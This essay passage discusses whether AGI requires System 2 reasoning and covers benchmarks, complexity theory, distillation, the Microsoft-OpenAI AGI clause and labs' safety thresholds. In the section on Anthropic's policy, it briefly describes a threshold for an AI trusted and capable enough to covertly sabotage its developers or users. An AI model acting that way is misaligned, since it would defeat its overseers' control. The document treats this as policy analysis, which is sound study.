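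OpenAI turned on two settings. One kept Sol's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

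Chollet accepted the settings because OpenAI had not made them for the benchmark and any customer could use them. He would still exclude a harness that contained knowledge of the games. That exclusion is sensible, since Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, had earlier scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses and reports their results separately. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own tools for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations.

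| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, Faisal ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 81.2%. The two columns have different uses. Someone choosing between models may want the same conditions for each, but a test of what a product can do should include the memory its customers get.

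ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

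With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. On these games, keeping track of earlier work helped much more than thinking longer about each move. That fits Evans and Stanovich's view that working memory defines Type 2 thinking, while slowness only tends to accompany it. Even with its effort set to "none", Astra may not have been playing by intuition, because a game takes many turns and each turn could build on the ones before. Both runs at "none" also cost more than the runs at maximum effort, presumably because the model needed more turns.

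In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, which it used to record the positions of objects and plan moves, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When another harness let it write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, then added code to handle combat and predict where the guards would walk. ARC Prize doesn't compare those results with people's, since its human players had no such tools.

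Once a model understood a game, it usually needed about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer, even after AI could finish the games. The models cost much more than people, however. The $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts at a game, at about $12.78 each, and the whole benchmark has only 135 games.

### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

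When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove a system was AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. One reason is that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Another is that the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so when models close one gap, ARC Prize looks for another. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will require systems to come up with new ideas rather than use known ones.

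ARC Prize announced its position before any model had scored above 1%, which helps answer the charge that skeptics of AI move the goalposts too. Its definition of AGI also covers every skill a person can learn, and no set of games could test them all.

Developers can also train for a type of game without seeing the actual games, which is another reason for caution. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic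 used or whether the later models, which scored much higher, have the same weakness.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, when o3 was still scoring 3% on ARC-AGI-2, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models had a more basic limit. They tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. Software checked every move the models wrote.

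The Apple researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used far fewer tokens. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped, which suggested that they had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

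Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listing Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together, and six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve these cases. Lawsen also argued that models stopped early on the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves was too long to write. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote it correctly.

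Lawsen later said that he wrote the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. His point about the impossible puzzles was right, but his point about length explains only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 10 disks needs roughly 10,000 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000, yet models were already failing at that size. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is also a different task from listing the moves, since many textbooks contain solutions.

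*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the tests and found some support for both sides. When given only solvable versions of the river crossing puzzle, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

A low error rate could produce such a collapse without any sudden loss of reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving a 3-disk puzzle and a 36% chance of solving one with 10 disks. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it has practically no chance. A model can therefore score zero on a long puzzle even if it gets nearly every move right, though this doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

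In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make language models more reliable on long tasks. For each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they gave fresh copies of a small language model the current position and the strategy. The copies voted, and the software accepted a move once it was far enough ahead. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. This shows that models too unreliable to finish 10 disks in one long answer can be part of a system that finishes 20. It doesn't show that a model could have planned this alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

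## Whether AGI requires System 2 reasoning

Reasoning models are far better at mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles than earlier language models, so slow reasoning is clearly useful. Some researchers go further and claim that no machine can reach AGI or human-level AI without System 2 reasoning.

### Who makes the claim, and why

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, gave an influential version of the view that AGI requires System 2 reasoning. In his NeurIPS conference lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) matched System 1 with the deep learning of the time and System 2 with its future. He listed the move from System 1 to System 2 among the things still missing for human-level AI.

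Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argue that machines need something like the slow thinking people do when habit fails them. In their example, someone driving home from work on a familiar road can chat with a passenger, but has to stop talking and think when construction blocks the way. Conscious attention holds only a few things at once, so thinking through a new situation takes several steps in a row. Goyal and Bengio argue that machines need a similar process to combine familiar ideas in new ways, and that more data and computing power are "important but insufficient" for this. One of Bengio's examples is escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest, which people can think of without having seen it done.

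Kim and Kim (2024) predicted in *System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment* that success on the ARC puzzles, and by extension progress toward AGI, would require models that "genuinely implement System 2 reasoning". The best models they knew of solved about 15% of ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, GPT-6.2, a reasoning model, had solved 95.8%, so in one sense they were right. But they also thought models needed an overhaul, including a stage that turns each picture into symbols, and general-purpose reasoning models seem to have succeeded without that overhaul.

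Other researchers have designed a separate component for slow thinking. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a machine with six modules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes its fast Mode 1, which goes straight from perception to action, and its slower Mode 2, which uses a model of the world. In the slower mode, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), one module proposes sequences of actions, others predict the results and score how undesirable they are, and the machine carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest score. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi of IBM argues for combining a language model that suggests an answer with a rule-based component that checks the answer's logic.

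Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, connected the two systems to DeepMind's levels. They added a column between narrow and general AI for what they call specialized generalists, which are expert at something and passable at most other things. The first stage requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one field and at least that of an unskilled person elsewhere. The second requires expertise in about 20% of typical tasks and the third in about 90%, and the standard for everything else also rises. The 20% threshold comes from the rule of thumb that 20% of a person's skills cover 80% of everyday situations, which is weak support for a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues consider System 2 essential for acquiring expert skills, but they define the stages by performance alone.

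One standard premise of the claim was that AI systems reason slowly only when a user prompts them to, but reasoning models have since removed it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, still call most AI systems powerful System 1 engines, but they now reject that premise because reinforcement learning has trained models to reason slowly without being prompted to. They instead see a gap in what happens between tasks, when a reasoning model stops thinking but a brain keeps activating and recombining ideas, a few of which reach conscious attention.

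### What one pass through a network can't do

The best argument that AGI requires System 2 reasoning comes from the mathematics of computation. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes all the tokens of its input at once, layer by layer. A transformer with 80 layers does at most 80 rounds of calculation before it produces its next token, however long the question is. It can do a great deal of work in each round, but each round can use only the results of earlier rounds.

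Computer scientists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if a circuit can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can check whether more than half of its inputs are 1, however many inputs it has. Essentially all known results place transformers that answer without a chain of thought inside TC0, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

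TC0 includes sorting a list and multiplying two numbers of any length. A circuit can multiply by computing all the partial products at the same time and then adding them together. So 17 × 24, Kahneman's standard example of System 2 thinking, doesn't inherently need a long series of steps. People do it in steps because they can't hold much in mind at once.

Written steps extend what a transformer can do, because each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. The model gains little if the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, but if it grows in proportion to the length, the model can keep track of a changing situation, such as the position of a piece that moves many times. With a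 polynomial number of steps (one that grows like a fixed power of the length), transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result. P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently.

### Five cups and a thousand shuffles

Suppose five cups labeled A to E stand in a row, and someone reads out a list of shuffles. The first shuffle swaps the first two cups, which turns ABCDE into BACDE. The second moves the first cup to the end, which gives ACDEB. The order matters, because the same two shuffles in reverse order would give CBDEA. The problem is to find the order of the cups after a thousand shuffles. Mathematicians call this multiplying permutations of five objects.

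The problem is easy if the model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, because each step then requires only the latest order and the next shuffle. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a transformer with one or two layers is enough. A person could do the same with a pencil in an hour or two.

A model that has to answer in one pass can't apply the shuffles one after another, but it can combine them in pairs, because two shuffles in a row always have the same effect as some single shuffle. The first round reduces the thousand shuffles to 500, the second to 250, and the tenth to one. A million shuffles would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of shuffles, but a long enough sequence still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

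A method that needs no extra rounds for a longer list exists for four cups, but nobody has found one for five. In 1986, David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve in a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed number of TC0's more powerful layers could therefore solve the five-cup problem only if they could solve everything in NC1. The claim that a transformer can't solve the five-cup problem in one pass depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different.

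*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) tested whether written steps help in practice. Li and colleagues trained transformers on the permutation problem and two others that also seem to require many steps in a row: squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a logic circuit. Models that learned to write steps always did better than models that answered directly, and the gap was largest when the models had few layers. However, Li and colleagues designed the steps by hand and measured whether a model could predict each step when all the earlier ones were correct, whereas a model working alone has to build on its own mistakes.

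Models can also learn such steps on their own. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyzes the task of following a chain of links to its end, which a transformer can't do in one pass if TC0 and NC1 differ. Rewarding only correct final answers can teach a transformer to follow the chain one link at a time, but only with the right training data.

### An assumption that nobody has proved

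Most experts believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but in June 2026 *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still described proving strong limits on TC0 as a central open problem. AI companies have since announced answers to several old questions in the theory of computation, so it is worth checking whether this is one of them.

As of early December, nobody seems to have proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. In November, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude of Valiant's conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, and proof-checking software accepted the formal version, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. That result is about circuits that add and multiply, so it doesn't separate TC0 from NC1.

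An OpenAI paper from the same month comes closer. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside researchers found in it an argument that any logic circuit for checking a list for duplicates needs a number of gates that grows faster than the list. Other specialists have yet to confirm the argument. Earlier results for general circuits on similar problems had shown only that the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to the input. But a circuit with a fixed number of layers can check for duplicates by comparing every pair of items at the same time. The problem is therefore in TC0, so a lower bound on the number of gates it needs can't show that some other problem is outside TC0.

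Wide agreement among experts may also be weaker evidence than it used to be. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, though Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who is helping to organize an independent review of the two announcements, had long doubted it publicly.

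If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be the same, the example of the cups would fail, but the wider argument could survive. Working out the output of a logic circuit is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently. A fixed number of layers would be enough only if everything in P were also in TC0. That would be even more surprising, although nobody has ruled it out either.

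### What the theory leaves open

Even if the assumption is true, the theory is about lists of unlimited length, while real tasks are finite. If each round of combining shuffles took two layers, a thousand shuffles would need 20 layers and a million would need 40. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 80 layers, so in principle a network of that size could handle either list in one pass. The shallow models of Li and colleagues suggest, however, that training might never find this solution.

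The limit also applies only to a model that has to produce its whole answer in one pass. An ordinary chatbot makes a new pass for every token, so even a model that predates reasoning models could track the cups by writing down their positions. The steps don't have to be text either. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* examines transformers that send their results through the same layers repeatedly. A model could also write a ten-line program and have an ordinary computer work through the thousand shuffles.

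So the mathematics supports only the conclusion that a system solving arbitrarily long problems of this kind needs to take many dependent steps somewhere, whether in its written reasoning, its hidden layers or its tools. It doesn't need to deliberate as people do or have a separate part for deliberation.

### Chess without looking ahead

Chess seems a good test of whether a machine can do without slow reasoning, because strong programs normally examine huge numbers of possible continuations. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to play without examining any.

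The training data came from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. The transformer learned to predict them from the position and the proposed move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does not search through the opponent's possible replies, and takes them into account only in whatever way its layers have learned to.

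The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved more than 90% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Most positions in a new game are unlike any in the training data, so it can't have relied on memory alone.

The result has several limits. In fast games, people have only seconds for each move, so they have little time for slow thinking. Against other computer programs, the transformer's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is partly because people resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on. The transformer was bad at finishing won games. When many moves were almost certain to win, it could switch between plans because it had no memory of the earlier ones. The researchers partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

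The experiment's largest limitation is that the transformer, which plays without search, got its skill from searches Stockfish had already done. Stockfish spent about a twentieth of a second searching for each estimate, so 15 billion of them would have taken a single computer about 24 years. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can do without slow reasoning when it chooses a move, but not that it could have become so good at chess if no slow reasoning had ever taken place.

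### Turning slow answers into fast ones

People make the same trade when they practice. Goyal and Bengio describe someone learning a foreign language, who at first applies the rules of grammar slowly and with effort, but later speaks fluently and may forget the rules. Zhang and colleagues want AI to gradually turn repeated System 2 reasoning into a System 1 skill in the same way.

Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2024) tried this with language models in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had a version of Llama 2 answer each question several times using a slow method, and kept the answers on which its attempts agreed. They then trained the same model to give those answers directly, without the intermediate steps. Nobody had to supply the right answers, because the researchers used agreement between attempts as a substitute for checking correctness.

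One task was to join the last letters of the words in a phrase. The model's accuracy when answering directly rose from 30% to 98%. That was much better than the slow method, probably because the researchers had removed the slow method's inconsistent answers before training. Another task was to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. Direct accuracy rose from about 56% to 76%, close to the slow method's 77%.

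The same approach failed on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The model got more than half of the problems right with a chain of thought but fewer than a tenth when it answered directly, and the extra training didn't help. Real reasoning may still be able to become intuition, since these problems need only a few steps, far fewer than the model's 80 layers, and a more gradual method worked better. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) removed the written steps a few at a time during training, and a different model then solved over half of the GSM8K problems without writing any.

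Both experiments turned slow reasoning into fast answers on a type of problem the model had practiced. This is compatible with Bengio's claim that slow thinking matters most in new situations. A driver who passes the same road block every day for a month no longer has to think about it, but did have to on the first day. Similarly, a machine that faces a new kind of long problem has no earlier reasoning about it to rely on.

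### Whether slow reasoning belongs in the definition

Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by its capabilities, not its processes. By that definition, a machine that gave every answer in a single pass would be AGI if the answers were good enough. It would not be AGI under a definition that requires System 2 reasoning.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because something can be necessary in practice without being part of a definition. The rules of a marathon require runners to cover the distance and don't mention training, although very few people could finish without it. Similarly, reaching AGI could require slow reasoning even if the definition doesn't include it. Zhang and colleagues already treat it this way, defining their stages by percentiles and including System 2 as part of the route.

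Subasioglu and Subasioglu do want a definition based on process. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which thinks as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which thinks the way people do, and point out that a machine could have either without the other. They propose five levels of AGI based on features of a system's design: the fusion of several senses through a body, built-in basic goals, knowledge structures that change with experience, closely connected expert modules, and a layer that coordinates them. Slow reasoning alone would not get a system to the higher levels.

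One of their objections is that definitions based on performance don't tell researchers what to build. That is true, but a definition doesn't have to. A hospital can define a successful vaccine by how many infections it prevents, even though that definition doesn't help a chemist make one.

Their other objection is harder to answer. A test score depends on both a system's ability and what it was trained on, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its conversation could be perfect, yet most people would hesitate to call it intelligent. A similar table for the five cups would need an entry for every possible list of shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cups, so lists of 25 shuffles alone would need about 10⁵²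 entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

Nobody can build such a table, so a machine that gives correct answers to long lists it has never seen must be working them out somehow. Good tests on new problems can therefore rule out pure memory without anyone looking inside the machine, but they can't rule out shortcuts that work on the test and fail elsewhere. Knowing how the machine reaches its answers helps to predict those failures. Someone who knew that the chess transformer had no memory of its plans could have predicted that it would make aimless moves in winning positions. Facts about process are therefore useful evidence of what a system can do, but that doesn't make them part of the definition of AGI.

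### The answer for each meaning of System 2

In the behavioral sense, a machine has System 2 if it can solve the problems that people solve by slow thinking. AGI needs this almost by definition, because a machine that matches people on most cognitive tasks can't fail at everything that takes them more than a moment's thought, such as planning a budget or finding the flaw in a contract. How much of this ability it needs depends on what "most" means. If AGI must pass 90% of tasks and a third of them require slow thinking, a machine that failed that third could pass at most two-thirds. But this requirement follows from any definition that compares machines with people, and it doesn't help engineers work out how to build a machine that meets it.

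The computational version, that a machine must take many dependent steps, is more informative and better supported. Practice can replace some steps on familiar problems, and a deep network can fit others into one pass. But a general system will meet long problems that nobody has prepared it for, and there is no known way to solve all of them without working through them step by step. So AGI probably needs slow reasoning in this sense, although the proof depends on an unproved assumption and the limits on problems of realistic length are looser than in theory. Every model that writes out its reasoning already meets this low requirement.

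There is little evidence that AGI needs a separate component for deliberation. SOFAI shows that one can help, and LeCun's design might turn out to be more efficient than today's models. But DeepSeek's published design for R1 uses the same network for slow reasoning and fast answers. Bengio didn't call for a separate rule-based reasoner either. He expected attention, which transformers already used to select the relevant parts of their input, to play a central part. Those who think a separate component is necessary would need to find a task that people can do but single-network models keep failing at, then show that adding the component fixes the failure.

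### Why slow reasoning is not enough

AlphaGo works in steps that depend on earlier ones, has a search procedure separate from its networks, and beats people at a game that demands slow thought. It has System 2 reasoning in all three senses when playing Go, but it can't do anything else. System 2 reasoning is therefore not enough for AGI, which also requires breadth.

Breadth and slow reasoning together may not be enough for AGI either. GPT-5 could reason about a very wide range of subjects, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing new memories. A chain of thought helps only during a task, and the model's weights are unchanged when the conversation ends.

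Suppose Ledger, the imaginary system that does many jobs but learns nothing from them, becomes an excellent reasoner. One client has an odd way of recording refunds, and Ledger needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning to work it out. If it handles 50 of the client's refunds a day, 250 days a year, it will use 125 million tokens a year working out the same rule. A new bookkeeper would work it out once, ask a colleague to confirm it, and remember it.

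Ledger could keep notes. A 100-token reminder would cut its token use to 1.25 million a year, and GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how useful this can be. But notes work best for knowledge that can be put into words. Goyal and Bengio point out that people can't fully explain how they ride a bicycle, and much professional skill is similar. An experienced auditor may sense that a set of accounts is wrong long before she can say why, and her written advice wouldn't give a beginner the same sense.

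Turning slow reasoning into fast skill is one way to fill this gap, and Zhang and colleagues want systems to do it continually as new tasks arrive. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages its earlier abilities. So far, developers have mostly done this training themselves, between model versions.

There is also some evidence that better reasoning doesn't automatically make models more general. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Until early 2024, a single factor accounted for as much as 92% of the differences in their scores, so a model that was good at one thing was usually good at the rest. After models that specialize in reasoning appeared, that share fell to about 64%, and gains on reasoning tests came with losses on tests of carrying out tasks. Part of the fall could be due to old benchmarks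 on which most models score close to 100%, because the small differences that remain are largely chance and no longer match differences on other benchmarks. The study ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the later models that mastered ARC-AGI-3.

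## Levels as triggers in contracts, company policies and law

A contract or law that depends on whether a system is AGI has to settle where the boundary lies, even though researchers can leave it open. A trigger is a stated condition, such as reaching a level, that brings a duty or a right into force. When money or permission depends on a vaguely defined trigger, each side has a reason to interpret the definition in its own favor, and someone has to decide between them.

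### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on OpenAI not having reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to July 2019. OpenAI needed a lot of capital but didn't want to become a product company, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them.

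A contract clause allowed OpenAI's board to cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that OpenAI's AI could outsmart humans, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, as heise online's *General artificial intelligence* explains.

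OpenAI was therefore both a party to the contract and the judge of whether AGI had been reached, and it stood to gain from declaring AGI. The charter's definition gave Microsoft little basis for disputing such a declaration. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says the clause is neither concrete nor easily observable, for much the same reasons that Morris and colleagues gave in 2023.

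An unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly added a financial threshold. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AGI meant systems that could outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected its first annual profit in 2029.

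The profit test does not measure intelligence, since one of two equally capable systems might fail it because a competitor was selling something similar for less. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because investors would lose their access only once OpenAI could pay them everything they were due. But in the wording Willison quotes, the systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits. Judging that ability requires a forecast, so the two companies could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had passed.

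In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed his company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The article contrasts this remark with the deal he later signed.

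An outside panel stops OpenAI from deciding alone whether its claim is right, but it doesn't supply the missing definition of AGI. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled the timing. Another term of the deal relied on a measurable quantity, computing power. Microsoft's models would be subject to computing thresholds if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared it.

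In April 2026 the companies largely dropped the trigger. The table compares the October terms with the new ones that OpenAI (2026) announced.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| License to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
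| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI for software that other programs call | Allowed for all products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz reports that OpenAI still pays 20% of its revenue, and that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether AGI has arrived before working out what each side owes. Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

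Just over four months later, OpenAI's president said he thought the company had reached AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have required an unnamed panel to apply an unpublished definition, with 20% of OpenAI's revenue at stake. The 2030 date does not require a panel to verify it.

If the original clause was also meant to keep a commercial partner from getting AGI, a fixed date doesn't achieve that, because the license runs through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds. OpenAI had already given up most of that protection in October 2025, when it extended the license to models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".

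### Anthropic's safety levels

AI companies have also set triggers for themselves, based on particular dangers rather than general ability. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI.

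Anthropic has gradually moved away from a single scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2024 it stopped applying the term "ASL" to models and used it only for sets of safeguards. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to helping someone make a biological weapon but far from being able to replace a research team, so a single level can't determine the right protections for both.

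Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, uses ASLs only to describe protections already in place. For future models it sets four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- being so widely trusted, and so capable of acting alone and covertly, that the AI could plausibly sabotage its developers or users in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely
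- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large research teams in fields such as AI

The research threshold shows how hard it is to define a danger in measurable terms. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities advance at twice the previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

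Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, training is effectively nine times as large. Two such years make it 81 times as large, so a year must bring an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one, to count as double speed.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it added that progress has to be faster than before, not merely faster than it would be without AI. For example, effective training might have been growing ninefold a year, but older sources of progress have weakened and it would now grow only threefold without AI tools. If AI tools keep it growing ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, because threefold growth would take two years to produce the same increase. The laboratory would then depend on AI for half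 its progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend has not changed. It reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing AI progress. The company admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Deciding whether a model is below the threshold is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That is a sensible way to handle a threshold that is hard to judge, at least where the duty takes little enough work to carry out early.

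Crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences than it used to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model past the research threshold in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

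Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps appoint directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information a reader would need to judge it.

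### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model is rated "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

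The extra duty applies at Critical because a model that can break into well-protected networks by itself could cause damage while its makers are still testing it, whereas a model that helps amateurs write malicious software is dangerous mainly once amateurs can use it.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if DeepMind took no precautions. The company tests its models against earlier warning thresholds so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches one of these levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one, DeepMind reviews the case that its safeguards are adequate. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

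Critical Capability Levels are different from the levels of AGI that DeepMind's researchers proposed in 2023. A model could reach the Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks while being only an Emerging AGI, or become a Competent AGI without reaching any Critical Capability Level.

The three companies don't track the same dangers.

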